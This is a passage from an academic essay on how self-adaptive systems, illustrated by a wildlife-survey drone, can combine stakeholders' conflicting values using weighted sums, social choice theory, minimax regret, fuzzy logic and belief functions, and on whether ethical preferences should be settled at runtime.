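A range of weights can represent the warden's judgement. Suppose the weight of quality stays at 1 and the weight of disturbance can be anything from 0.8 to 1.2. The software ranks one flight above another only if the first scores higher at every weight in the range. As before, the low flight wins at 0.8 and the high flight at 1.2, so the software ranks neither above the other. With the better lens, the high flight still loses at 0.8, scoring 0.43 against the low flight's 0.48, so the software still does not rank it above the low flight.

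The planning step may then receive several options, none of which is best. The economist Amartya Sen holds that a choice is justified if no available option is better, which would permit either flight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection to such permissive views, that a series of justified choices can leave someone worse off. This is a practical risk for a system that replans every few seconds. If each change of height lowers the survey's quality by 0.01, a drone that starts at 60 metres with a quality of 0.80, climbs, and returns to 60 metres ends with a quality of 0.78. Both moves were permissible, because neither new flight was worse than the one before it at every weight. John Broome answers the objection by arguing that a person who has chosen one option should stick with it unless she repudiates the earlier choice. To follow this rule, the drone would at least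 have to record what it chose and why.

Weighted sums also let a gain in one value make up for a loss in another. Chang reports that some philosophers deny this for certain values, and mentions John Rawls's view that one person's benefit cannot compensate for another person's hardship. In the drone's score, sharper pictures for the biologists can cancel out a resident's loss of privacy, so the total does not show her loss even though she gets nothing in return.

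Some compromises can never win under a weighted sum. Suppose a flight at 50 metres scores 1 for data quality and 0 for calm, a flight at 120 metres scores 0 and 1, and a flight at 85 metres scores 0.4 on both. If the weights add up to 1, the flight at 85 metres always scores 0.4, but one of the other two scores at least 0.5 because either quality or calm has at least half the weight. The biologists and the residents might still prefer the flight at 85 metres to one that gives one side nothing.

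The engineers might replace the weights with a fixed order of priority, such as privacy before data quality. The drone would then abandon an entire survey rather than show one garden fence slightly more clearly. Chang argues more generally that values have no fixed ranking in the abstract. An emergency doctor could save more lives by working 20 hours a day instead of 16, but she does not misjudge the value of life if she spends some of the extra hours on good meals. Rules can allow for this without weights. De Sanctis and colleagues mark each clause of the care robot's rules with a plus for every principle it supports and a minus for every principle it sets back, but they assign no amounts. One clause leaves the training room door open if the room is too warm and the patient agrees. It has a minus for privacy and a plus for avoiding harm. The marks show what the patient gives up, and the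 patient rather than a formula decides that it is worth it.

Contested readings raise a different problem for weighted sums, because even with equal weights the result can depend on the units. Engineers could define disturbance as the equally weighted sum of the wardens' three measures. With time in minutes, plan A scores 10 + 10 + 1 = 21, plan B scores 2 + 16 + 8 = 26 and plan C scores 4 + 8 + 2 = 14, so C has the lowest disturbance. With time in hours, the totals are about 10.2, 2.4 and 4.2, so B has the lowest, although nobody's view of the animals has changed. Engineers usually avoid this by rescaling every measure to run from 0 to 1, but then somebody has to decide what counts as 1. If the longest reaction that anyone can imagine is an hour, the difference between one minute and eight almost disappears.

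A weighted sum can still be useful as a convention. According to Chang, Aristotle denied that money measured all values but hinted that it might do so well enough for practical purposes. An operator and the stakeholders could likewise agree on weights as a compromise between the readings. A warden could accept this compromise without accepting that the sum measures what she means by disturbance.

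### Combining people's rankings

Ajmeri, Murukannaiah and Singh (2020), in *Ethics in Self-* Sociotechnical Systems*, describe ethics as combining one party's concern for another with a notion of justice. The notion of justice becomes necessary once the drone has to respond to several parties at once. If the engineers give up on weights and ask each stakeholder only to rank the options, they need a rule for turning those rankings into a group decision. Social choice theory studies such rules.

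Majority voting works for the wardens' original plans. Plan C beats A by two votes to one because the wardens who count animals and add up time prefer it. It also beats B by two votes to one, with support from the wardens who add up time and look at the longest reaction. Suppose instead that one of the four animals in plan C reacts for nine minutes and the others for ten seconds each. The total is then 9.5 animal-minutes and the longest reaction is nine minutes. The warden who counts animals ranks the plans B, C, A, the one who adds up time ranks them C, A, B, and the one who looks at the longest reaction ranks them A, B, C. One majority prefers A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A. Whichever plan the drone chooses, two of the three wardens would prefer the same alternative.

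In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty extends beyond majority voting. He showed that when a finite group of two or more people rank three or more options, no rule for combining their rankings can satisfy all of four conditions. The rule must produce a complete group ranking without cycles for every possible combination of individual rankings. If everybody ranks one option above another, the group ranking must do so too. The group's ranking of two options may depend only on how people rank those two. Finally, there must be no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences always become the group's.

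Without the condition about pairs of options, the drone could switch heights for no reason that the stakeholders would recognise. Engineers may be most tempted to give up this condition because it looks technical. Suppose 40 stakeholders rank three options, and the software gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. Twenty-two people prefer 110 metres, then 60 metres, then waiting until tomorrow. The other 18 prefer 60 metres, then waiting, then 110 metres, because they think blurred pictures are not worth any disturbance. The flight at 60 metres wins with 58 points, against 44 for 110 metres and 18 for waiting. On the last day of the survey, the drone can no longer wait. Now 110 metres wins by 22 votes to 18, although nobody has changed their mind about either height or lost their first choice. This could happen whenever conditions change, because the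 analysis step in a self-adaptive system then draws up a new list of options.

Some group decisions are not arbitrary, despite Arrow's result. If everyone has a favourite height and likes other heights less the further they are from it, majority voting produces no cycles, and with an odd number of voters the median favourite wins. This often no longer holds when the options differ in two respects, such as height and time of day. Engineers can also avoid the theorem by asking how strongly people feel, for example on a scale from 0 to 10. If they add up the answers, they assume that a biologist's 7 and a villager's 7 stand for equally strong feelings, and nobody has a good way to check this.

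People may also misreport their rankings. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that, under any rule that picks a single winner from people's rankings, there is some situation in which somebody does better by giving a false ranking, if at least three options can win and no one person always gets her way. A resident who would be content with 100 metres may put 120 metres first because she expects the biologists to exaggerate in the other direction. The software would then be combining rankings that are no longer evidence of what people want.

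These theorems concern plurality, and they assume that all stakeholders understand the options in the same way. Stakeholders probably do when the options are flight plans with heights and times. But when they rank "a low-disturbance flight" against "a high-quality flight", two people who give the same ranking may have different flights in mind.

### Effects on analysis and planning

The analysis step in a MAPE-K loop needs a test for whether a requirement is satisfied. Each warden could supply one by setting a limit, such as three reacting animals, nine animal-minutes in total, or 90 seconds for the longest reaction. With these limits, plan A in the original example passes only the test of the longest reaction, plan B only the count of animals, and plan C only the total time. The same flight would therefore trigger an adaptation under one reading but not under another. If the engineers let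 failure on any one test trigger a change, the drone will reject all three plans.

The disagreement may not matter if the limits are more generous. If the wardens allow five animals, 12 animal-minutes and three minutes, plan C passes every test, although only one warden thinks it is the best plan. Engineers can sometimes avoid ambiguity, then, by asking what people would tolerate instead of what they would prefer. But to check whether this works they have to apply all the readings, so they first have to know that the readings exist.

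De Sanctis and colleagues consider the robot to be in an ethically respectful state when no rule is triggered, provided that the rules are complete for the people and the context. The robot's enforcement software can test whether a rule is triggered, and it followed the rules correctly in every test, but it cannot test whether the rules are complete or whether a patient's idea of "privacy" matches the one in the rules.

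Conflict checkers have a related limitation, because they can detect a clash between two rules only if developers have specified which actions exclude each other. In the care robot's model, the developers specified that the robot must never have to open and close the door at the same time. That conflict is easy to foresee. It is harder to foresee that continuing to record a patient anonymously might conflict with her withdrawal of consent, because whether it does depends on what she meant. A checker compares written rules, so it will not find two readings of one rule unless somebody has written both down.

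Some conflicts depend on events that nobody expected, such as a new community event. Autili and colleagues call these conflicts latent. Suppose the conservation agency wants a close photograph of every stork's nest once a week, and the villagers want no flights within 100 metres of their houses. For years the storks nest in dead trees at the far side of the wetland, and the drone satisfies both requests. Then a pair nests on the roof of the school, close to the houses, and the requests conflict. A checker could have found this conflict before launch if an engineer had included rooftop nests in the model. If the villagers make their request only after launch, the engineers cannot have checked it against the agency's request beforehand.

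## Choosing when all three sources are present

When storks nest on the school roof, the drone has to choose a height even though nobody has settled the conflict between the agency and the villagers. It may have no data on whether the birds have started to breed. Perhaps nobody has asked the people next door what they expect, and "privacy" may mean different things to different people.

Suppose the planning step has found four flights past the school. The highest, at 140 metres, breaks the 120-metre limit in the operator's authorisation, so the software removes it. The other three have these invented scores out of 10, where higher is better:

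| Flight | Accuracy | Calm animals, ordinary season | Calm animals, breeding season | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Middle | 7 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| High | 3 | 9 | 9 | 8 |

One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Software can discard a dominated option without asking anyone for weights, but none of the three flights is dominated in either season. The low flight is the most accurate, and the high flight is best for calm and privacy. The middle flight is better than the low one on calm and privacy, and better than the high one on accuracy.

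Three people have given weights to accuracy, calm and privacy, in that order. A researcher gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a resident 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, and a ranger 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. In the ordinary season, the low flight therefore scores 0.6 × 9 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.1 × 2 = 7.4 for the researcher. The other scores follow in the same way:

| Season and flight | Researcher | Resident | Ranger | Average | Largest regret |
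|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, low | 7.4 | 3.5 | 6.2 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| Ordinary, middle | 7.1 | 5.8 | 7.5 | 6.8 | 1.9 |
| Ordinary, high | 5.3 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 2.1 |
| Breeding, low | 5.9 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 5.2 |
| Breeding, middle | 6.2 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 2.5 |
| Breeding, high | 5.3 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 0.9 |

A person's regret is the highest score any flight would have given her minus the score of the flight the drone makes. In the ordinary season, the high flight's largest regret is the researcher's, at 7.4 − 5.3 = 2.1, and the others have none. The minimax regret rule selects the flight whose largest regret is smallest, which is the middle one. Maximin, which is based only on each flight's lowest score, also selects the middle flight. Choosing by average score selects the high flight. In the breeding season, all three rules select the high flight.

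### A small error about the season

The drone may have only a probability *p* that the breeding season has begun. It can then work out each person's expected score, the average of her scores in the two seasons weighted by their probabilities. For the middle flight, the largest regret is the resident's, at 1.9 + 0.6*p*. For the high flight, it is the researcher's, at 2.1 − 1.5*p* as long as *p* is below 0.5. These two regrets are equal when 2.1*p* = 0.2, which gives a *p* of about 0.095.

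A drone that minimises the largest regret will therefore fly at the middle height if its estimate of the probability is 8 per cent, and high if the estimate is 11 per cent. Few biologists would claim to know the date of the first egg precisely enough to tell these two estimates apart. With maximin, the drone stays at the middle height until the probability passes 83 per cent. With averages, it flies high whatever the season.

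Even the order of the arithmetic can change the decision. If the software first calculates the regrets in each season and then averages them, the switch comes at 0.111 instead of 0.095. At a probability of 0.10, the drone therefore flies high under one version of the regret rule and stays at the middle height under the other. An engineer could easily implement one version without noticing that there was a choice.

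### Probabilities for facts

Autili and colleagues leave open whether probabilistic, fuzzy or evidential representations are best. The answer probably differs between parts of the same decision.

Somebody can check later whether the storks have laid eggs, so a probability is a suitable way to express the drone's uncertainty about it. The drone may have several models that give different probabilities. *Many-objective Self-adaptation under Model Uncertainty* (Camilli, Mirandola and Scandurra, 2025) adds Bayesian model averaging to the MAPE-K loop for such cases. The software averages the predictions of all the models, weighted by plausibility, instead of picking the most plausible one. It revises the weights as observations come in. In tests on a rescue robot and a team of surveying drones, the systems met their requirements significantly more often with averaging than with a single chosen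 model.

Suppose a model based on the calendar puts the probability of the breeding season at 0.02, and one based on temperature puts it at 0.20. If the first has a weight of 0.6 and the second 0.4, the average is 0.092, just below the threshold at which the drone climbs. If a warm week makes the weights equal, the average rises to 0.11 and the drone climbs. Averaging uses all the evidence, but it cannot make the decision less sensitive to that evidence.

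Giving the researcher, the resident and the ranger a weight of one third each is a decision about how much each person counts, not an estimate of how likely each is to be right. Only one of the models can be right about the eggs, and further observations will favour it. But nothing the drone observes could show which person's weights are correct, even if a correct set exists.

The same problem affects probabilities for the meaning of a word, because they only make sense if one reading is correct. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) discusses epistemicism, the view that even a vague word such as "heap" has a correct reading, with an exact boundary that we may not know.

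### Degrees of satisfaction

A system can also partly satisfy a requirement. *RELAX*, a paper submitted in 2009, introduced a requirements language of the same name for adaptive systems. Engineers first separate the requirements that must always hold, such as the height limit, from those the system may relax when conditions are bad. They then rewrite the relaxable ones with phrases such as "as early as possible" or "as few as possible". For the storks, the rewritten requirement might be "The drone SHALL disturb AS FEW birds AS POSSIBLE."

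The language defines these phrases using fuzzy logic. A fuzzy set contains a thing to some degree between 0 and 1, whereas an ordinary set either contains it or does not. "As few as possible" stands for a fuzzy set in which zero birds has a degree of 1 and larger numbers have lower degrees. The degree measures how close a known number of birds is to being as low as possible and, as before, is not a probability.

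The definition does not fix how fast the degree falls. In a colony of 40 birds, it might fall evenly from 1 when no birds are disturbed to 0 when all 40 are, so a flight that disturbs four birds would satisfy the requirement to degree 0.9. If the degree instead fell evenly to 0 at five birds, the same flight would satisfy it only to degree 0.2. *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) objects that stakeholders may not be happy with how designers relax a requirement. *RELAX* does have stakeholders decide which requirements can be relaxed, but in its case study of a smart home for a 65-year-old widow, the researchers inferred that decision from a written description of the project.

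Fuzzy degrees suit requirements that have no sharp limit, provided everyone agrees whether more or less is better. They don't settle a dispute over what to count, because the wardens who measure disturbance by the number of animals would need a different curve from those who measure it in minutes.

Seasons can be fuzzy too. In March, the storks may be building nests but have no eggs, so that "breeding season" applies to degree 0.3 and "ordinary season" to degree 0.7. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) combines such degrees with minimax regret by multiplying the regret in each state by the degree to which the state applies:

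min over *c* of max over *s* of *μ*(*s*) × [best score available in *s* − score of *c* in *s*].

Here *c* is an option, *s* is a state and *μ*(*s*) is the state's degree. In the example, each state combines a season with one person's view. The middle flight's regrets are at most 0.7 × 1.9 = 1.33 in the ordinary season and 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75 in the breeding season. The high flight's are at most 1.47 and 0.27. The middle flight has the smaller maximum, so the drone flies at the middle height. But if 0.3 is a probability, the expected scores favour the high flight, whose largest regret is 1.65 against the middle flight's 2.08. Software can therefore choose the wrong height if it stores 0.3 for the breeding season without recording whether it is a degree or a probability.

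The drone might not need the label if a biologist scored the three flights directly for birds that are building nests. For a state as familiar as nest-building, this seems better than treating it as a mixture of two others. If calm then fell by three tenths of the difference between the two seasons, her scores would match the expected ones, and the drone would fly high under the regret rule.

### Evidence that leaves something open

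Probabilities have to add up to 1, even when the evidence is thin. The theory of belief functions, also called Dempster–Shafer theory, lets some of the evidence remain uncommitted by using a mass function, which spreads a total of 1 over sets of possibilities instead of single ones. The belief in a claim is the mass of the evidence that implies it, and its plausibility is the mass of the evidence that does not contradict it. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2018) reviews the ways of making decisions with this theory.

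A blurred picture of the roof might give a mass of 0.05 to "breeding", 0.80 to "ordinary" and 0.15 to "one or the other". The belief that the storks are breeding is then 0.05, and the plausibility is 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20. The regret rule switches at 0.095, which lies between these values, so the picture does not settle how high the drone should fly. If the software needs a single number, it can divide the uncommitted mass evenly, a method that Denœux traces to Smets. The result is 0.125, and the drone flies high. Because this choice depends on the even split, a better picture may help more than a more elaborate calculation.

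This representation also works for preferences nobody has observed. If the operator has asked no one whether residents object to the drone, the belief that a given resident objects is 0 and the plausibility is 1. If she has asked all of them and half object, both are 0.5. A single probability of 0.5 could describe either case, but only the first gives her much reason to ask residents.

Ayub and Wagner (2020), in *What am I allowed to do here?*, stored social norms as intervals of this kind on Pepper, a humanoid robot. They drove it to ten places on a university campus, including kitchens, libraries and bathrooms. At each place, it could ask up to three yes-or-no questions about which of its actions were allowed, because the researchers expected more questions to annoy people. It learned, for example, that it could watch people in a library but not in a bathroom, although it had to film the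 bathroom for about 20 seconds before it could recognise it.

The intervals expressed less doubt than they could have. After a single "yes", the robot set both ends of the interval to 1, as if the matter were certain, and only a later conflicting answer widened it. All the answers also came from the experimenter, so the intervals could not show disagreement between people. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2022), which uses the same theory to learn norms from instructions, adds that moral norms must rest on more than empirical matters. Collecting more answers would not meet that requirement, because the intervals would still only describe what people allow.

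### Sets of weights

Earlier, a range of weights represented one warden's judgement. A set of weights can also represent people who disagree about how much privacy matters, and even someone who refuses to give weights. In *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026), stakeholders gave very different weights to objectives such as economic performance and security of supply. One declined to weight the environmental objectives because long professional experience made it hard to state a general preference from the measures on offer. To respect this refusal, engineers would have to allow every possible weight for those objectives. If the ranger refused to weight any of the drone's three criteria, engineers could rule out only dominated flights for her, and none of the flights is dominated.

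*On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) uses language models to generate weights for two hospital planning problems, then treats the range of results as the set of possible weights and protects against the worst case in that set. This is an easy way to test whether a plan depends on exact weights. But a model's answers may vary much less than the views of patients and staff, so the worst case in the set may be far from the worst case for a real person.

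One decision can use all four representations. The drone might use a probability for the eggs, an interval for a resident whom nobody has properly consulted, a fuzzy degree for "as few birds as possible" and a set of weights for the three people. But it still needs a rule for combining these to choose a height.

### What the average assumes

Averaging, like adding up people's ratings, assumes that a point means the same on everyone's scale. The high flight wins by 0.1, so stretching the researcher's scale slightly would reverse the result. Some people, and some moral theories, may offer only a ranking. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) points out that a ranking can't be multiplied by a probability to get an expected value.

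That paper recommends stochastic dominance, which can work with rankings. To apply it here, we treat the three people's views as equally likely and list each flight's scores from worst to best. In the ordinary season, the middle flight has 5.8, 7.1 and 7.5, and the low flight has 3.5, 6.2 and 7.4. The middle flight dominates the low one because it is ahead at every position. The high flight has 5.3, 7.7 and 7.7, so neither it nor the middle flight dominates the other. In the breeding season, the middle flight's scores fall to 5.2, 5.4 and 6.2, and the high flight dominates both others, which explains why the rules agree then. The researcher is still worse off with the high flight, but the method lets anyone else's gain make up for her loss. It also assumes that one person's score can be ranked against another's, though this is a weaker assumption than an average needs.

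The average also depends on which people are listed. Adding a second researcher with the same weights as the first makes the middle flight win by about 6.9 to 6.5. Denœux gives an investment example in which splitting one economic scenario into two, according to whether there is life on Mars, changes the best choice under an average. That change is absurd because life on Mars doesn't affect the investment. A second researcher, however, also has to work with the pictures, so it may be fair to count her.

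The weights can also change with the context. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) imagine a robot in a burning hospital that can save either a patient or a store of scarce insulin. It starts with a credence (degree of confidence) of 0.6 in utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences, and 0.4 in deontology, which judges them by rules. The robot has too little time to predict how long a blockade will keep insulin scarce, so Szabo and Modgil multiply its credence in utilitarianism by 0.1 when it evaluates saving the insulin, but not when it evaluates saving the patient. After rescaling, its credences for the insulin option are about 0.13 in utilitarianism and 0.87 in deontology.

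They then prove that, for a broad class of methods, such adjustments can make an option win even though every theory ranks another option higher. In one example, the first theory scores the insulin 1 and the patient 0, and the second scores them 4 and 3, so the insulin ranks higher under both. The credences in the two theories are 0.6 and 0.4 for the insulin, but 0.13 and 0.87 for the patient. The weighted averages are therefore 2.2 for the insulin and 2.61 for the patient, and the robot saves the patient. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined, and argue that the result is not necessarily a defect.

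Weighting people's views differently for each height would be hard to defend for the wetland flight. If the researcher, the resident and the ranger all preferred the middle flight, none of them would have a reason to accept the high one merely because the software had used those weights. When a forecast is unreliable, it seems better to widen the range of scores that depend on it than to give another person's view more weight.

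### Worst cases and regrets

Maximin chooses the middle flight in the ordinary season because its lowest score, the resident's 5.8, is higher than the high flight's lowest score, the researcher's 5.3. Maximin compares only the lowest scores, so the drone would still fly at the middle height even if the high flight scored 10 for both the resident and the ranger. That may be right when the lowest score means a serious harm, but here it means slightly blurred pictures.

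Minimax regret compares people's losses instead of their scores. It must treat a loss of 2.1 for the researcher as worse than a loss of 1.9 for the resident, so it also needs comparable scales. Like the points system for rankings, it can make the choice between two flights depend on a third. If fog rules out the low flight, which the drone was not going to make, the researcher's best available score drops to 7.1 and the high flight's largest regret falls from 2.1 to 1.8. The middle flight's largest regret stays at 1.9, so the drone switches from the middle flight to the high one.

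The illegal flight can have the same effect. If it scores 2 for accuracy and 10 each for calm and privacy, and the software removes it only after calculating the regrets, the largest regrets are 3.4 for the middle flight, 2.1 for the high one and 2.2 for the illegal one. The high flight now wins, although the drone's legal options haven't changed. Engineers therefore have to apply the legal limits before they calculate any regrets, rather than only check that the chosen flight is legal.

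*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) warns that a guarantee of low regret for one set of options does not generally carry over to another, so it tries to learn each stakeholder's weights instead. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) illustrates a related problem with a diner who chooses a restaurant and then a dish. Once she sits down, the other restaurants are no longer options, and the rule may no longer recommend the dish she had planned to order. A drone could likewise abandon a plan halfway through without having learned anything new about the birds or the people.

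### Unanimity, or a person

The engineers could avoid comparing people's scores by applying the earlier test for a range of weights and rejecting a flight only if every admissible set of weights favours the same alternative over it. This removes the low flight in the breeding season, because all three people prefer the middle one, but removes nothing in the ordinary season. A stricter version keeps only flights that are best for at least one person. In the ordinary season, it removes the middle flight because nobody ranks it first, even though it is the best compromise under two of the three rules.

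*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) mentions that both versions have the advantage of returning fewer options as the decision-maker's beliefs become more definite. The worst-case rule usually returns a single option even when she knows nothing. If a drone reports three acceptable flights, its report at least shows how little its information settles, but the drone can make only one of them.

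It could accept any flight that scores at least a minimum for everyone. With a minimum of 5, the middle and high flights both pass in the ordinary season. With 5.5, only the middle one passes, and with 6, none does. The result then depends on the choice of minimum, as it depended on the weights before.

The drone could also ask a person. This assumes that the person can answer in time, has information the software lacks, and is entitled to decide for the others. The answer may depend on who holds the controls, because the researcher's weights favour the low flight and the ranger's favour the high one. The drone also has to fly at some height while it waits. If it stays at the middle height while the operator is away, the resident gets the middle flight although nobody chose it.

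### How one source changes another

Suppose nobody has asked the resident, so her column is missing from the ordinary-season table. The averages for the other two people are 6.8 for the low flight, 7.3 for the middle and 6.5 for the high. The middle flight also has the lowest maximum regret, 0.3, and the highest minimum score, 7.1. All three rules now agree, but only because the person with most to lose is missing. An engineer who compared them would probably take their agreement as a sign that the decision was safe.

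Misreading the context changes the numbers in the table. If the storks are breeding but the drone's software classifies the season as non-breeding, the regret rule sends the drone to the middle height. The ranger then gets 5.4 instead of the predicted 7.5, when the high flight would have given her 7.7. With averaging, the same mistake does not change the choice, because the drone flies high in both seasons. How accurately the drone must identify the season therefore depends on its decision rule.

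Both errors can occur because the operator has never spoken to the resident. The operator then lacks both her weights and her knowledge of the season. She may see the nest from her kitchen window and know that the birds are sitting on eggs.

The privacy scores also depend on one reading of an ambiguous expectation, that the resident does not want to be recognisable in a picture. If she means instead that no drone should fly over her garden, all three flights violate her wishes about equally, and each might score 3 for privacy. In the ordinary season, the averages then become 6.0, 6.2 and 5.4, and the middle flight replaces the high one as the best choice. In the breeding season, the high flight is still best under averaging, maximin and minimax regret. Asking her what she means is therefore worthwhile before the birds breed, but once they have started, her answer would not change this decision.

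The software can also leave out a person, mistake the season and misunderstand a word, yet still choose the right height for the drone because the errors happen to cancel out. So a good result on one flight is weak evidence that the software has represented any of the three correctly.

### Who chooses the rule?

In the ordinary season, choosing between averaging and minimax regret means choosing between the high flight and the middle one. The researcher gains 1.8 from the middle flight, and the resident gains 1.9 from the high one. Whoever picks the rule decides which of them benefits, even a programmer who accepts a software library's default. That makes the choice of rule an ethical one, and it seems to require a further rule.

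*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* describes MacAskill's search for "second-order norms" for people who find several moral doctrines appealing. But someone can also be uncertain about second-order norms, and then needs third-order ones.

One possible test of a rule is whether it selects itself when used to choose among rules, but the result may depend on which rivals are included. Suppose the choice is between averaging and minimax regret, and the stakeholders judge each rule only by the flight it produces in the ordinary season. Averaging produces the high flight and minimax regret the middle one. Averaging favours the high flight, so it selects itself. Maximin favours the middle flight, so it selects minimax regret. With only these two flights to compare, minimax regret favours the high one, so it selects averaging over itself. Adding "do what the researcher wants" to the candidate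 rules brings the low flight back into the comparison, and minimax regret then selects itself.

Another approach starts from conditions that any reasonable rule should meet. Denœux recounts a result by Arrow and the economist Leonid Hurwicz about decisions in complete ignorance. Adding options should not reverse a choice between the old ones, relabelling and duplicate states should make no difference, and a dominated option should not be chosen. Together with some technical assumptions, these conditions imply that only the best and worst results of each option count. Denœux regards this as a strong argument for the Hurwicz criterion, which ranks options by a weighted sum of the two, with the weight reflecting pessimism.

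The drone would then fly at the middle height in the ordinary season if the weight on the worst score is above about 0.29, and high if it is below. Somebody still has to choose that weight. A deeper problem with applying the result to people is that Arrow and Hurwicz were concerned with states of the world, only one of which will turn out to be actual, whereas the researcher, the resident and the ranger are all actual. A rule based only on the best-off and worst-off of them ignores the third. The condition about duplicates, which is sensible in the case of life on Mars, would give a village of 500 people with the same view no more weight than one person.

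The regress can sometimes be stopped without a theory of which rule is right. In the breeding season, the averaging, maximin and regret rules agree, so the engineers can fly high without choosing among them, provided that the table includes every stakeholder. A person can also act well by following a rule without first proving it correct, just as she can reason without first justifying logic. That helps someone who already has the right rule, but it does not show an engineer which one to install.

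When the rules disagree, somebody has to end the regress by deciding which one to use. The agency, the researcher and the villagers might agree on averaging before they know which flights it will favour, each for their own reasons. Their agreement would give the operator some authority to use the rule, but it would not prove that averaging was fair or bind anyone they had left out. The researcher could still point out that two other respectable rules would have given her the sharper pictures.

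## Whether ethical preferences should be settled at runtime

Somebody has to choose the rule for combining people's preferences, but they need not make every choice before the first flight. Autili and colleagues want a self-adaptive system to settle ethical preferences while it operates, by acquiring, negotiating and revising them as people and situations change, always within the law. They do not set out their argument in numbered steps, but it seems to rest on four claims:

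1. Engineers cannot fix all the ethical preferences that matter before deployment.
2. Operation supplies the information they lacked.
3. A system can represent this information and act on it correctly.
4. Legal limits and records keep the resulting behaviour acceptable and accountable.

If all four are true, a system could settle ethical preferences at runtime. Whether it should do so also depends on how it compares with simpler designs, such as a drone that always takes the most cautious option or one whose operator makes the difficult choices.

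Autili and colleagues pose ten research questions and say they propose no concrete solution. They plan to build prototypes and test them in simulations, case studies and user studies. No implementation of the whole research agenda seems to have appeared by early October 2026, so the evidence for the four claims comes from related projects, some by the same researchers.

### What engineers can fix before launch

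Engineers will certainly miss some preferences. A resident may not know what she thinks of drones until one hovers over her garden, and nobody expected storks on the school roof. But engineers may still be able to settle most preferences in advance. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* identified the conflict over outdoor tracking before any patient encountered it. Autili and colleagues accept this kind of early work and want runtime reasoning to complement it.

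They do want to change what engineers write down. An ordinary requirement might tell the drone to stay above 100 metres near houses. An ethical meta-requirement specifies how the system will acquire, represent, update and enforce ethical preferences later. The architecture then contains "empty slots", which the system fills during operation. An invented meta-requirement for the drone might look as follows:

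```
META-REQUIREMENT M1: Flights near houses
ACQUIRE    Ask every household within 150 metres of a planned
           route before the first flight, then every six months.
           Accept objections by telephone at any time.
REPRESENT  Store each answer with its date and the situations
           it covers. Keep "not asked" separate from
           "does not object".
UPDATE     Apply a new objection from the next flight. Apply a
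           withdrawal only after checking with the household.
ENFORCE    Remove every flight that breaks the law or goes
           against a stored objection. If none is left, skip
           this stretch and alert the operator.
```

M1 contains no flying height, so engineers can write it before they know what anyone prefers, but it does contain several ethical decisions. A woman who cuts reeds by the houses but lives two kilometres away has no say. Each household can veto any flight past it. If the conservation agency wants a close photograph of the nest on the school roof and one neighbour objects, the drone will skip the nest, however many people want the picture. The engineers have settled that conflict before launch, without knowing it would arise.

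If engineers cannot foresee everyone's preferences about flights, they probably cannot foresee everyone's preferences about procedures either. Autili and colleagues could reply that people agree on procedures more easily. Neighbours who would never agree on a height might accept that each household should have a say, and M1 would need revision less often than a list of heights. That is plausible, but the runtime system's success then depends on people agreeing on a procedure before the first flight.

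A drone could do without M1 if it always took the most cautious option. In the school example, it would fly high in every season. Compared with the flights she likes best, the researcher would lose 2.1 points on her ten-point scale in the ordinary season and 0.9 in the breeding season. But a drone that averaged the three people's scores would also fly high in both seasons, so a one-line rule would produce the same flights as software that had elicited three sets of weights, estimated the season and recalculated the scores each time. The extra reasoning is worthwhile only if it changes the drone's behaviour often enough, as it might under the minimax regret rule.

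Some systems have no cautious option. When the patient with the body sensors asks for privacy just after the software has assessed her risk as high, continuing to monitor her ignores her request, but stopping could lead to her death. Skipping a drone flight is usually less serious, although a bird colony might collapse unnoticed if the drone skipped too many. The patient example is therefore a better argument for runtime reasoning than Autili and colleagues' drone example.

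Engineers could also leave the choice to an expert operator, like the pilots who set the vigilance threshold for a herd. An operator who sees a funeral can respond to it even if nobody listed funerals in advance, and people know whom to blame if she gets it wrong. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of a workshop on verifying such systems, describes a prototype called DAISY that divides the work in a similar way in emergency departments. DAISY applies clinicians' rules to a patient's vital signs and symptoms and suggests diagnoses and investigations, but a clinician makes the final judgement.

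A drone operator is in a weaker position than a clinician because she may have only seconds to decide and the residents have not asked for her services. But software has no more authority to decide for them than she does. Her main disadvantage compared with software is that she is slower, which matters little if the drone can wait at a safe distance while she thinks.

### What engineers can learn from operation

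One advantage of waiting until runtime is that engineers learn which questions they need to ask. In the imaginary survey, each stakeholder judged three options in each of 200 contexts, which made 600 questions. Suppose the drone encounters only 30 of these contexts in its first year. Each person then has 90 questions to answer, which takes 15 minutes instead of an hour and 40 minutes. People can also answer from experience, because they have heard the drone by then.

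The information may still come too late for the first decision. When the drone encounters its first funeral, it has to do something before anybody can tell the operator what it should have done. What the operator learns there will help at a second funeral if the mourners want the same thing.

Collecting more data can remove uncertainty about what people prefer, but it cannot resolve their disagreements. Suppose exactly half of a village's 2,000 residents object to low flights. If the operator surveys ten residents at random, her estimate has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points, and surveying 400 reduces it to under five. The larger survey makes her much more certain that the village is evenly divided, but she still does not know how high to fly.

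Some disagreements rest on facts, and evidence gathered while the system is running could settle them. The wardens' dispute over disturbance may be partly of this kind. People may also change their views after talking to one another, but a drone that collects their answers separately gives them no chance to talk.

Some information also arrives much sooner than the rest during operation. The drone's camera detects within seconds that birds have taken off, and the operator may hear complaints within days, but a fall in the number of breeding pairs might take five years to become clear. By then, the software could have adapted thousands of times to takeoffs and complaints. This risks giving early signals more influence than late ones simply because they arrive first.

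### From recommendations to enforcement

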